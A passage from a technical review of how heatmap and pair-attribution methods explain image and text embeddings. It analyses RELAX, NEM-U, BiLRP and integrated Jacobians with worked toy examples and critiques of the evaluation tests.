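$$U_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{n} M_{ij}(n)\,\big(s(h,\bar h_n) - R_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{n} M_{ij}(n)}$$

In the husky picture, the masks that keep the husky have similarities of 1.0 and 0.8, with a variance of 0.01. Those that keep the snow have similarities of 1.0 and 0.4, with a variance of 0.09, so the snow's RELAX score is nine times as uncertain as the husky's.

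This variance measures how much the rest of the picture still matters when a mask keeps the pixel. It is not a margin of error, because even with a million masks, which would give the snow's score almost exactly, the variance would still be 0.09.

U-RELAX sets a pixel's score to zero unless its variance is below a threshold, which is the mean or median variance of the image multiplied by a constant. If the husky and the snow are equally large, the mean variance is 0.05. With this mean and a constant of 1, U-RELAX keeps the husky's score and removes the snow's, although adding the snow to a blank picture doubled the similarity from 0.2 to 0.4. Wickstrøm and colleagues used the median and a constant of 1 in their main experiments. By definition, these settings set the scores of about half the pixels in every image to zero, however stable those scores are. In a photograph of two birds, the filter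 removed the one in the background.

REPEAT instead measures uncertainty by running RELAX ten times with fresh masks. In each run, a pixel counts as important if its score is at least the mean of that run's heatmap. A pixel that is important in a proportion $p$ of the runs has uncertainty $p(1-p)$. This is zero if the pixel is always or never important, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if it is important in half the runs.

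Wickstrøm and colleagues motivate the change with two pixels that score 5.6 ± 0.1 and 5.6 ± 1.2 when the threshold is 2. A method based on variance would rate the second as uncertain, even though both are almost sure to pass. A pixel can also be uncertain when its score varies little. If a pixel's score averages 2.05 across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1, it passes in only about seven runs out of ten, and REPEAT would give it an uncertainty of 0.21.

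The two measures also give different results for the snow in the husky picture. The threshold is 0.8, the mean of the two regions' scores. With 1,000 masks per run, the snow's score would stay around 0.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.013, so it would almost never exceed the threshold. REPEAT would therefore rate the snow as certainly unimportant, while RELAX gives it the highest variance in the picture.

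REPEAT's published formula also weights each pass by the pixel's score divided by the highest score in that run. A pixel that passes all ten times with 90% of the highest score gets $p = 0.9$ and an uncertainty of 0.09 instead of zero, while a background pixel that never passes gets an uncertainty of zero. This weighting lets users rank the important pixels, but it mixes how important a pixel is with how certain its importance is.

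Using more masks makes the runs more alike, so fewer pixels pass the threshold in some runs and fail in others. Wickstrøm and colleagues use about 1,000 masks per run partly because they want more variation between runs. REPEAT's uncertainty therefore depends on how much computation the user allots, and it does not measure uncertainty in the encoder. Because the threshold is the mean of the image's own scores, some pixels will count as important even in a photograph of an empty sky.

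### Predicting the mask in one pass

RELAX runs the encoder 3,000 times per picture and REPEAT about 10,000 times, so both are too slow for live video. In *Finding NEM-U*, Møller, Igel and colleagues (2024) instead train a second network to predict the mask. It is based on the U-Net, a network for dividing pictures into regions. One half of a U-Net compresses the picture, and the other half, the decoder, builds a full-size map from the intermediate results. In NEM-U, the compressing half is the encoder under study, which stays frozen. Training adjusts only the decoder, which has about 9 to 10 million parameters.

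Let $m$ be the predicted mask, $x_m$ the part of the picture that it keeps and $x_{\bar m}$ the part that it discards. The loss for one picture is

$$L = -\lambda_1\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x), f(x_m)\big) + \lambda_2\,\|m\|_1 + B$$

The loss falls as the kept part's embedding approaches that of the full picture. The term $\|m\|_1$ measures the size of the mask, and without it the best solution would be to keep everything. The last term, $B$, is meant to push the mask's values towards 0 or 1. Møller and colleagues reason that a half-transparent object would influence the embeddings of both the kept and the discarded part, so they want to penalise masks for which those two embeddings are similar. A term that does so is

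$$B = \mathrm{sim}\big(f(x), f(x_m)\big)\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x_m), f(x_{\bar m})\big)$$

The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign and would reward similar embeddings, which is probably a misprint.

For the husky picture, we measure the mask's size as the share of the picture it keeps, and leave out $B$. With the paper's settings of $\lambda_1 = 1.5$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$, keeping everything gives a loss of −1.5 + 1 = −0.5. Keeping only the husky gives −1.2 + 0.5 = −0.7, the lowest of the four options. The settings determine how far similarity can fall in exchange for a smaller mask. Møller and colleagues looked at masks for validation images and chose values that gave sparse, coherent ones.

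Once trained, NEM-U takes about 0.002 seconds per image on a fast graphics card, compared with about 2 seconds for RELAX. But each encoder needs its own masking network, which Møller and colleagues trained for ten rounds on either 2,501 or 10,000 images. Judging by the number of passes through the encoder, this training takes roughly as much computation as making 50 to 200 RELAX heatmaps, so NEM-U saves computation only for users who need many explanations. Training also requires gradients through the encoder, which RELAX does not need.

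The masks also depend on the training images. NEM-U tended to produce denser masks when Møller and colleagues trained it on COCO, which has smaller objects, than when they trained it on Pascal VOC. The encoder was the same, so part of the difference must come from the masking network. A NEM-U mask gives a set of pixels that together preserve the embedding, but its values are a poor guide to which pixels matter most. The user can easily check a mask by embedding the masked picture and measuring how close the result is to the original embedding.

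*NEMt*, a follow-up for medical images, adds labels to the loss so that the mask explains a chosen diagnosis. This makes it a prediction-level method. It also smooths the masks to reduce artefacts.

### What masking cannot separate

Two parts of a picture can contribute to its embedding in very different ways and still produce the same RELAX heatmap. Suppose a picture consists of parts A and B, and its embedding has a similarity to the original embedding of 1.0 when both parts are visible and 0.2 when both are hidden. The table shows three ways the parts might combine.

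| How A and B contribute | Only A kept | Only B kept | Score of each part | Average over all masks | Variance for each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Each adds the same amount | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| They matter only together | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

Each part scores 0.2 above the average in every row. If the picture also contained some irrelevant background and the plotting software stretched the scores over the full colour range, the three heatmaps would look identical.

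RELAX's variance does differ between the cases, but U-RELAX can remove the wrong parts when it filters by that variance. If A and B matter only together, and the input also has an equally large background that has no effect, the background scores 0.4 with a variance of 0.12, while A and B score 0.6 with a variance of 0.16. U-RELAX then removes A and B and keeps the background, whether its threshold is the mean or the median variance.

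Methods also give different results when parts of an input are redundant. If a picture shows two similar dogs and either is enough to preserve the embedding, hiding one has no effect, so a method that hides one part at a time would rate both as unimportant. RELAX highlights both. NEM-U would probably keep only one, because adding the other makes the mask larger without improving the embedding similarity.

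Møller and colleagues' measurements suggest that such redundancy is common in some encoders. On Pascal VOC, the masks for a SimCLR encoder kept about 21% of the image, and the embedding of that part had a cosine similarity of 0.90 to the original embedding. The discarded part scored slightly higher, at 0.93. On COCO, the masks kept only 6%, with a similarity of 0.82, while the discarded part reached 0.96. The pixels these masks keep are enough to reproduce most of the embedding, but they aren't necessary for it. For a DINO encoder on Pascal VOC, the kept part had a similarity of 0.93 and the discarded part only 0.68, about the same as after removing half the pixels at random. The DINO mask therefore comes much closer to showing which pixels are necessary.

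Another problem is that masked pictures look unlike the photographs in most training sets. When a mask replaces snow with a flat patch, the embedding may move because the snow was removed or because the patch was added, and the similarity score doesn't show which. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge this and tested RELAX with random noise that matched the data's average brightness and variation. The heatmaps located objects about as well as before, and the researchers conclude that the unnatural look did not affect the explanations. But noise looks artificial too, and two heatmaps can both fall on the object while highlighting different parts of it.

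Møller and colleagues made a similar comparison when training NEM-U and found no obvious advantage for either plain masking or noise, although individual results changed considerably. For a supervised encoder on Pascal VOC, the share of the mask's total weight inside human-drawn object boxes fell from 82% with plain masking to 50% with noise. For SwAV, a self-supervised encoder that learns by assigning views to prototypes, the share rose from 74% to 80%. The encoders had not changed, so the filling must have affected the masks.

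Masked autoencoders may avoid this problem because He and colleagues trained them on pictures with most of the patches missing. Leaving patches out of the input, instead of painting over them, would make the masked picture resemble the training data. Even then, the remaining patches may be redundant or matter only together.

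## How well do heatmaps of an embedding hold up when tested?

Researchers have no correct heatmap to compare a method's output with when an encoder has millions of weights, because they can't work out by hand how much each input contributes to the embedding, as they could for a toy encoder. Instead, they check for properties that a good heatmap should have. For example, hiding the top-ranked pixels should change the embedding a lot, and scrambling the encoder's weights should change the heatmap. In many papers, researchers also give a heatmap a better score if it highlights the objects in a picture, although the encoder may not rely on those objects.

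### Latent shift

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the highest-scoring parts of an input with the values of a reference input and measure how far the embedding moves:

$$\text{latent shift} = \|f(x) - f(x_{\text{masked}})\|$$

A larger shift in the embedding means the heatmap does better on the test. The toy encoder $f(x) = (x_1 + x_2,\; x_2)$ maps the input (1, 2) to (3, 2). With (0, 0) as the reference, hiding $x_2$ moves the embedding to (1, 0), a distance of about 2.8, while hiding $x_1$ moves it to (2, 2), a distance of 1. This matches the ranking from integrated gradients, which gave $x_2$ a score of 10 and $x_1$ a score of 3.

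The test used three small encoders: a denoising autoencoder for MNIST digits, a recurrent network that reconstructs heartbeat recordings, and a SimCLR encoder for CIFAR-10 photographs. In all three, hiding the top-ranked parts moved the embedding further than hiding the same number at random. The shift grew fastest over the first few parts and more slowly after that, as it should if the ranking is good. Integrated gradients produced the largest shifts on every encoder.

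Beating a random order is only weak evidence that a heatmap is accurate, however. The test is also a weak check on masking methods such as RELAX, because it does what they do: it hides pixels, embeds the result and records the change. If the encoder reacts to the values that replace the hidden pixels, and not to the loss of the originals, the heatmap and the test will both contain the same error. Integrated gradients has a similar advantage when the test takes its replacement values from the method's reference input.

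The latent shift also includes changes in the embedding's length, which a search by cosine similarity ignores. Halving both inputs of the toy encoder moves the embedding by 1.8 without changing its direction. A heatmap could therefore score well by highlighting pixels that only make the embedding longer.

### Insertion and deletion curves

Most work on classifiers tests heatmaps with deletion and insertion curves. A deletion curve tracks the model's output as pixels are removed, starting with those the heatmap ranks as most important. An insertion curve tracks the output as pixels are restored to an empty or blurred image in the same order. Lin and colleagues used insertion curves to test COCOA. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) point out in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that the output can be a class probability or the similarity between two embeddings.

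In the previous section's husky picture, the similarity to the full picture was 0.8 with only the husky visible, 0.4 with only the snow and 0.2 with neither. If a heatmap ranks the husky first, the insertion curve goes through 0.8 and 1.0, which average 0.9, and the deletion curve goes through 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.3. The score is the difference, 0.6. A heatmap that ranks the snow first scores 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the correct heatmap scores higher.

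The subtraction is common, but it discards useful information. The table shows the subtraction for the earlier example of a picture with two equally important parts, A and B.

| How A and B contribute | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Each adds the same amount | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| They matter only together | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The two scores, taken separately, distinguish the three cases, which RELAX heatmaps cannot do, but the difference between the scores is the same in all three. The deletion score depends on the encoder as well as the heatmap. When either A or B is enough on its own, no ranking of the two can bring the deletion score below 0.6, so differences in deletion scores between encoders are weak evidence about heatmap quality.

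Møller and colleagues state that the area under one curve determines the area under the other if both curves use the same fill. This holds for their printed deletion formula, which removes the least important pixels first. But in the usual test, the two curves are computed from different masked pictures, as the husky example shows.

Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a masking network directly on these curves. It averaged 0.494 for insertion minus deletion across four image classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE, but ranked only fifth on one of the four. Since Ra-NEM optimises the same score, its higher average mostly confirms that the training worked. The score also depended heavily on how the hidden pixels were filled. On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 when they were set to zero and 0.261 when they were blurred, though it beat RISE and integrated gradients with every fill.

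The curves also hardly penalise a heatmap for marking too much. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, compared two heatmaps for one picture of a digit. One marked 25% of the pixels as relevant and the other 89%, yet their insertion scores were 0.981 and 0.986. They propose a new score that subtracts the size of the marked area, and train a method to maximise it. On CIFAR-10, their method led on the new score but did worse than Grad-CAM on deletion, at 0.581 against 0.384, where lower is better. They attribute this to pictures with several informative regions, any of which may be enough for the right answer. Penalising size also biases the score towards small masks, even when the model uses the whole picture.

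Both of these 2026 papers experimented only on classifiers. For embeddings, Møller and colleagues, who developed NEM-U, warn that insertion and deletion curves may mislead because distances in a space with many dimensions are hard to interpret. They instead divide the cosine similarity between the masked and full pictures' embeddings by the size of the mask. NEM-U scored higher than U-RELAX on this measure for SimCLR and SwAV, but lower for DINO and a supervised encoder. NEM-U's best result was 14.1 for SimCLR on COCO, against 4.1 for U-RELAX, but its masks had a slightly lower similarity, 0.82 against 0.84, and scored higher because they were much smaller. A useless mask that kept 1% of the picture and had a similarity of 0.2 would score 20.

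### Do the heatmaps fall on objects?

Localisation tests compare a heatmap with the boxes or outlines people have drawn around objects. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside an object. Relevance rank is the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the objects, where k is the number of pixels the objects cover. Relevance mass is the share of the heatmap's total score that lies inside the objects. Because an embedding has no class, researchers merge all the objects in a picture into one region.

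In the original tests of RELAX, Wickstrøm and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from Pascal VOC and 1,000 from COCO. For SimCLR on VOC, the highest-scoring pixel in RELAX's heatmap fell on an object in 68.7% of the pictures, compared with 59.9% for a gradient heatmap. On COCO, the figures were 85.2% and 75.9%. RELAX also scored higher than the gradient methods for SwAV and a supervised encoder.

Those gradient heatmaps averaged the derivatives of all the embedding's coordinates, and that average changes when the embedding space rotates, so they were weak baselines for RELAX. Møller and colleagues later used Crabbé and van der Schaar's wrapper for the gradient methods, and RELAX still outperformed those methods. The table shows the results on VOC.

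| Method | SimCLR, rank | SimCLR, mass | DINO, rank | DINO, mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELAX | 0.709 | 0.612 | 0.761 | 0.642 |
| U-RELAX | 0.619 | 0.661 | 0.714 | 0.726 |
| NEM-U | 0.692 | 0.710 | 0.738 | 0.749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.530 | 0.536 | 0.576 | 0.584 |
| Plain gradient | 0.508 | 0.505 | 0.565 | 0.547 |

RELAX has the highest relevance rank, largely because it orders every pixel, but it also gives the background a score, which lowers its relevance mass. NEM-U has the highest relevance mass, largely because it sets much of the background near zero, but it orders the remaining pixels less well. For DINO, Møller and colleagues also tried the encoder's own attention map, which shows how strongly the network weights each patch when it combines them. This map requires no explanation method, and it scored 0.687 on both measures, well above integrated gradients.

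They also measured complexity, the entropy of a heatmap's scores, because they reasoned that people find concentrated heatmaps easier to read. For SimCLR on VOC, RELAX scored 10.60, integrated gradients 10.26 and NEM-U 9.99. The maximum for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels is 10.82, so RELAX's heatmaps were about as spread out as one that covers 80% of the picture evenly, and NEM-U's were about as spread out as one that covers 44%. Once trained, NEM-U was also faster than the gradient methods, taking 0.002 seconds per picture, compared with 0.007 for a plain gradient and 0.072 for integrated gradients.

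NEM-U's localisation depends heavily on the two weights in its loss, although its developers describe the method as robust to these settings. In their own results for the supervised encoder on VOC, halving the weight on mask size reduced the relevance mass from 0.823 with the chosen settings to 0.479, below every other method in the comparison, including the plain gradient at 0.537.

These scores are also hard to judge in absolute terms. A random ranking would have an average relevance rank equal to the share of the picture that the objects cover, and neither group reports that share. A fixed blob in the middle of every photograph would probably score higher than a random ranking, since photographers tend to centre their subjects.

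The bigger problem is that a localisation test is valid only if the encoder relies on the objects. Suppose an encoder represents the husky picture mainly by its snow, so that keeping only the snow preserves most of the embedding. An accurate heatmap would highlight the snow and fail the pointing game, while a method that outlined the dog regardless of the encoder would pass. The test would score the misleading heatmap higher when a user most needs an accurate one.

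A localisation score depends on both the heatmap's quality and the encoder's behaviour, so it cannot measure either alone. RELAX's pointing-game score on VOC was 72.6% for the supervised encoder and 68.7% for SimCLR. SimCLR's score may be lower because the encoder relies more on backgrounds or because RELAX explains it less accurately.

These are early results, and the newest self-supervised encoder in them is DINO, from 2021. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) used the same generation of DINO, and explained a class score instead of the embedding. Gradient heatmaps for vision transformers often contain grid patterns because these networks cut a picture into patches. To suppress these patterns, DAVE averages over slightly rotated and noisy copies of the picture. On DINO, it scored best on both localisation measures, while a rival method, LeGrad, came last on one, with 29%, and second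 on the other, with 82%. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are also vision transformers, so their gradient heatmaps may well contain similar patterns, but the scores for DINO are not a reliable guide to how the methods would rank on these newer models.

### Testing a heatmap with a classifier

Monotonicity is the correlation between the size of pixels' scores and a classifier's uncertainty about its answer when those pixels are removed. If a heatmap ranks pixels well, removing a high-scoring pixel should make the classifier less certain than removing a low-scoring one.

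SimCLR and SwAV don't output class probabilities. Wickstrøm and colleagues used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to judge the heatmaps of all their encoders. The table gives their results in percent. The last row comes from their tests of different thresholds for U-RELAX, which removes pixels whose RELAX score has a high variance.

| Method | Supervised | SimCLR | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradient | 12.8 | 14.8 | 14.6 |
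| RELAX | 18.3 | 20.2 | 21.3 |
| U-RELAX | 23.6 | 22.9 | 18.3 |
| U-RELAX, threshold 5% lower | 17.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 |

"RELAX: Representation Learning Explainability" concludes that removing uncertain pixels can make a heatmap more faithful. Its method for doing this, U-RELAX, raised the score for two of the three encoders and lowered it for SwAV. The gain also disappears with a small change in the uncertainty threshold. For SimCLR, lowering the threshold by 5% takes U-RELAX from the best score in the table to below the averaged gradient. The pixels' variances, which measure uncertainty, must be so close together that a slightly lower threshold removes many more pixels. The threshold was chosen using these same tests, which makes the reported gain look more dependable than it is.

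Even without this problem, the scores would be weak evidence about the encoders. The test measures whether a heatmap for SimCLR highlights pixels that AlexNet relies on, and AlexNet is a different network with different training. Most networks can recognise a dog only when it is visible, so this is close to another localisation test. A heatmap that correctly showed SimCLR relying on the snow would probably score badly.

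Møller and colleagues repeated the test with one network, a ResNet-50 classifier, in both roles. They made heatmaps for its last embedding layer and judged them by its output. NEM-U scored highest at 0.568, followed by integrated gradients at 0.512. RELAX scored 0.463 and U-RELAX 0.441, so RELAX lost its lead over the gradient methods, and removing uncertain pixels no longer helped. The plain gradient scored lowest at 0.400.

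This is a fairer test, but it still uses a prediction to judge an explanation of an embedding. A heatmap therefore scores lower if it highlights pixels that affect only the part of the embedding that the classifier doesn't use. The network was also trained on labels, so its embedding is probably closer to its predictions than a self-supervised encoder's would be.

### Randomised weights

A method that only finds edges or outlines objects can produce convincing heatmaps without explaining anything about the encoder. One way to detect this is to randomise the encoder's weights, which removes what it had learned. If the method does explain the encoder, the heatmap should then look different.

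Wickstrøm and colleagues applied a version of this test to REPEAT. They measured how much more complex a map becomes when random weights replace the trained ones. They counted a positive score as a pass because they assumed that a trained network should produce a concentrated map and a random one a disordered map. With a ResNet-50 and photographs from VOC, REPEAT scored 0.48 and RELAX −0.08. With a vision transformer, REPEAT scored 0.13 and RELAX −0.07. Integrated gradients and the other gradient methods had negative scores with both networks.

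These scores are for the uncertainty maps that accompany the heatmaps, so they don't show whether the heatmaps themselves would pass. Both encoders were also trained with ImageNet labels, so the result may not hold for self-supervised ones. The test compares only how complex the uncertainty maps are with trained and random weights. A map could become more disordered with random weights and still mark the wrong pixels as uncertain for the trained encoder.

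Another weakness of RELAX's uncertainty maps is that the variance is almost the same everywhere, which helps to explain why U-RELAX is sensitive to its threshold. The maps' entropy on VOC was 10.82, which is the maximum for a 224 by 224 picture to two decimal places. REPEAT's maps had a lower entropy of 9.97 and do single out some regions.

The REPEAT paper also tested whether total uncertainty is higher for satellite images, which look nothing like the encoders' training photographs, than for ordinary photographs. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance, REPEAT scored 1.000 with the ResNet-50 and 0.973 with the transformer. RELAX scored 0.000 with both because it gave every satellite image less uncertainty than the ordinary photographs. Integrated gradients, with uncertainty measured by hiding random pixels, scored 0.998 with the ResNet-50 but 0.002 with the transformer,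 so a user who relied on it to flag unfamiliar images would get opposite results from the two encoders.

The Ra-NEM paper reports the rank correlation between the original network's heatmap and the randomised network's, averaged over its classifiers. A value near zero is good, and Møller and colleagues found 0.016 for integrated gradients, −0.017 for RISE and 0.051 for Ra-NEM. NEMt, the label-based follow-up to NEM-U, had a correlation of 0.186, so a little of its pattern remained after randomisation removed everything the classifier had learned. The test can catch a method that ignores the model, but it cannot show that a heatmap is right, because pure noise drawn afresh each time would also have a correlation near zero.

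### What people prefer

Wickstrøm and colleagues also showed 13 people ten photographs from VOC, each with six heatmaps in random order, and asked them to pick one heatmap per photograph. RELAX received 79 of the 130 votes, U-RELAX 29, three gradient methods 21 in total, and random noise one. None of the participants had helped to develop the method, and some knew nothing about machine learning.

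When several heatmaps marked the same object, some participants said they preferred RELAX because it covered the object, while the gradient methods traced its edges. For some photographs, they disagreed with most of the options and would have drawn something else, but they had to choose one. The study was small, and most participants came from one country and a narrow range of ages.

Participants chose the heatmap that best matched how they would explain the important content of the photograph, which they could do without knowing that an encoder was involved. The votes show that people find RELAX's heatmaps natural, which matters if someone is going to use them. But if the encoder had relied on the snow around a husky, a heatmap that correctly highlighted the snow would probably have lost to one that highlighted the dog.

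## Why does a model place two inputs close together?

Suppose a photo search for a husky in the snow returns a wolf in the snow. A heatmap of each photo can show that the animal and the snow both raise the similarity score, but the two heatmaps don't show whether the encoder matched the husky with the wolf. A similarity score is a dot product, so each term multiplies a value from one input by a value from the other. A full explanation therefore needs a score for each pair of parts, one from each input.

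Take the toy encoder $f(x) = (x_1 + x_2,\; x_2)$ and the inputs $x = (1, 2)$ and $y = (2, 1)$. Their embeddings are (3, 2) and (3, 1), and the similarity is 9 + 2 = 11. Because the encoder is linear, each embedding is a sum of one vector per input part:

$$f(x) = (1,0) + (2,2), \qquad f(y) = (2,0) + (1,1)$$

Multiplying out the dot product gives four smaller dot products, one for each pair.

| | $y_1$ contributes (2, 0) | $y_2$ contributes (1, 1) | Total |
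|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ contributes (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| $x_2$ contributes (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 11 |

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, start from the same decomposition. For any linear encoder $f(x) = Wx$, where $w_i$ is the $i$th column of $W$,

$$f(x)\cdot f(y) = \sum_{i,j} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_i\, y_j$$

Rotating the embedding space doesn't change the dot products $w_i \cdot w_j$, so it doesn't change the table. Dividing every cell by the product of the two embeddings' lengths, √13 and √10, gives a table for their cosine, which is about 0.96.

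The row totals, 3 and 8, form the heatmap for $x$ when $y$'s embedding stays fixed, and the column totals form the heatmap for $y$. If the table compares $x$ with itself instead of with $y$, the row totals become 3 and 10, the same scores that Crabbé and van der Schaar's label-free wrapper gave for $x$.

A part's heatmap score is the total of its pair scores, so it doesn't show which parts of the other picture contributed to it. Suppose a husky picture and a wolf picture each consist of an animal and some snow. In one encoder, each animal contributes (2, 0) to its picture's embedding and the snow contributes (0, 2). In another, all four parts contribute (1, 1). Both encoders give both pictures the embedding (2, 2), so the similarity is 8 and every part has a heatmap score of 4 in either case. But the first encoder's pair scores are 4 for animal with animal and for snow with snow, and 0 for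 the mixed pairs, while the second encoder's are 2 for every pair. The pair scores therefore show that the first encoder matches animal with animal and snow with snow, while the second doesn't distinguish animals from snow.

### Passing a similarity back to pairs of parts

A deep encoder is not linear, so algebra alone does not divide its embedding among the input parts. BiLRP, the method of Eberle and colleagues, divides it with layer-wise relevance propagation, working backwards from each embedding coordinate in turn, for both inputs. If $R_i^{(m)}(x)$ is the score that part $i$ of $x$ receives when coordinate $m$ is the target, and the embedding has $h$ coordinates, the score for a pair is

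$$R_{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} R_i^{(m)}(x)\, R_j^{(m)}(y)$$

In the toy encoder, the parts of $x$ score 1 and 2 on the coordinate $x_1 + x_2$, and the parts of $y$ score 2 and 1, so the products for the four pairs are 2, 1, 4 and 2. On the coordinate $x_2$, the parts of $x$ score 0 and 2, and the parts of $y$ score 0 and 1, which adds 2 to the last pair and nothing to the others. The totals are the entries in the table above.

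This takes $2h$ backward passes through the network, or 768 for the small version of DINOv3. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) reports about two minutes per pair of sentences on an older graphics card, with embeddings of 768 numbers. But the scores for one input do not depend on the other input, so a user who compares one sentence with many others can reuse its scores.

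Images can require much more computation. Eberle and colleagues explained similarities between activations of VGG-16, an older image classifier, which come to 8,192 numbers for a picture of 128 by 128 pixels. They saved time by randomly projecting these numbers down to 100. Such a projection preserves dot products only roughly, so BiLRP explains a slightly different similarity from the one the user started with. If the projection matrix has Gaussian entries, a dot product of 0.5 between two vectors of length one will typically be off by about 0.11.

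The scores also depend on the rule for passing them down. A neuron $k$ with score $R_k$ divides it among the neurons below in proportion to their contributions:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,\rho(w_{jk})}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}\,\rho(w_{j'k})}\, R_k, \qquad \rho(w) = w + \gamma \max(w, 0)$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight that connects it to $k$, and $\gamma$ is a number the user chooses. A larger $\gamma$ gives more credit to positive weights. Consider an encoder with a single output, $3u - 2v$, and compare the input $u = v = 1$ with itself. The embedding is 1 and so is the similarity. This is what the rule gives with two settings of $\gamma$:

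| Pair | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ with $u$ | 9 | 2.25 |
| $u$ with $v$ | −6 | −0.75 |
| $v$ with $u$ | −6 | −0.75 |
| $v$ with $v$ | 4 | 0.25 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

Both columns add up to the similarity, but the first contains a score four times as large as any in the second. With $\gamma = 0$, BiLRP reduces to a simpler method that multiplies the two input values by the mixed second derivative of the similarity. Derivatives are noisy in deep networks, so Eberle and colleagues use a positive $\gamma$ to suppress the noise, but this also shrinks real evidence against a match.

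To test the method, they wrote a program that counts the matches between two sequences of six digits and trained a small network to reproduce its counts almost perfectly. The correct explanation is therefore the matching digits. BiLRP with $\gamma = 0.09$ came closest to it, ahead of the version with $\gamma = 0$, which added some spurious negative scores. But they also needed the known answer to find that a small positive $\gamma$ works best. They had no such answer for VGG-16, where they set $\gamma$ to 0.5 in most of the early layers and lowered it in steps to 0 in the last ones.

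Some of the matches pictured for VGG-16 are plausible, such as the eyes of two birds, while others are surprising, such as a horse's muzzle matched to a sheep's head. The pair scores add up exactly to the similarity only if the network's bias terms are zero. Otherwise, part of the similarity comes from the biases and can't be assigned to any part of the input.

### Integrated Jacobians

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extend integrated gradients to pairs. (This Möller is not the Møller who developed NEM-U.) Their method needs a reference input for each of the two inputs, $r$ for $x$ and $s$ for $y$. It moves from $r$ to $x$ in small equal steps and computes the encoder's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every embedding coordinate with respect to every input value, at each step. The average of these tables is the integrated Jacobian $J^x$.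 The same procedure from $s$ to $y$ gives $J^y$, and the score for a pair is

$$A_{ij} = (x_i - r_i)\,(y_j - s_j) \sum_k J^x_{ki}\, J^y_{kj}$$

The two integrals separate because each encoder processes its own input without access to the other. With enough steps, the scores add up to

$$\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} = \big(f(x) - f(r)\big)\cdot\big(f(y) - f(s)\big)$$

This equals the similarity $f(x)\cdot f(y)$ if both references have an embedding of zero. In the toy encoder, the reference (0, 0) has a zero embedding, and the method reproduces the scores 2, 1, 4 and 4. With (1, 0) as the reference for both inputs, the scores become 0, 0, 2 and 4. These add up to 6, so the table leaves out 5 of the total similarity of 11, and $x_1$ no longer contributes to any match because it equals its reference value.

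For text, Möller and colleagues use a sequence of padding tokens, the filler that makes short texts as long as others, as the reference. They subtract its embedding from every embedding so that the reference's own embedding becomes zero. The cosine is undefined for a zero vector, so they use the dot product instead. Because these changes alter the similarities, they have to fine-tune the encoder afterwards.

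They describe the loss in quality as modest. On a standard benchmark of sentence pairs, the cosines from their best encoder had a rank correlation with people's ratings of 0.876 before the changes and 0.859 after. But the pair scores explain the dot product, whose correlation was only 0.826, so a user who wants exact totals loses about 0.05 in correlation compared with the ordinary encoder and cosine. *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers*, a 2024 follow-up, works on unmodified encoders, but its scores no longer add up to an exact total. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) write in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that these approximate scores correlate sufficiently with the exact ones.

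With a finite number of steps, the total differs slightly from the similarity, and this error is easy to measure. In the same encoder, the error averaged 0.005 after 50 steps when Möller and colleagues explained the similarity in terms of the token vectors at layer 9. For layer 7, they needed 1,000 steps to reach 0.002. For the earliest layers, the error had not begun to converge after 2,500 steps, the most they could run. A RoBERTa-based encoder of the same depth had an average error of 0.01 at the input itself, so the number of steps a user needs depends heavily on the model.

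The paper calls the scores "provably correct" because of the equality, but the equality only concerns their sum. A table with 2.75 in each of the toy example's four cells would also add up to 11. A small attribution error rules out a numerical mistake in the integral, but it can't confirm that the reference was sensible or that a particular cell is right.

### Which words make two sentences similar?

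BiLRP needs special rules for transformers, the networks behind most text encoders. Vasileiou and Eberle treat the attention weights, which determine how much each token takes from the others, as constants in the backward pass. They do the same with the divisor in the layers that rescale activations. The relevance scores then add up to a total much closer to the similarity. However, a word gets no credit for changing the attention weights, which may be how some words affect the similarity.

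Researchers tested the pair scores on a task with a known answer. They fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language encoder, so that the dot product of two sentences' embeddings counted the nouns they shared. The correct table therefore has entries only where a noun in one sentence is paired with the same noun in the other. BiLRP's tables had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the correct ones, compared with 0.67 for simply multiplying the token vectors and 0.62 for the derivative-based method.

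In a second test, on ordinary sentence pairs, they ranked the tokens of one sentence by their total scores, added them back one by one and measured how quickly the embedding approached that of the full sentence. BiLRP's ranking worked best across models and datasets. This is weaker evidence about the scores for token pairs, because the test uses only each token's total and the distance doesn't involve the other sentence. The noun task does test the pair scores, but counting shared nouns is much simpler than judging meaning.

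Vasileiou and Eberle added up the scores of all token pairs in 1,379 sentence pairs by part of speech. In Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT fine-tuned for similarity, nouns paired with nouns, with verbs, and with the separator (a marker that BERT adds at the end of a sentence) had the highest totals. Pairs of verbs and pairs of nouns with adjectives also had high totals.

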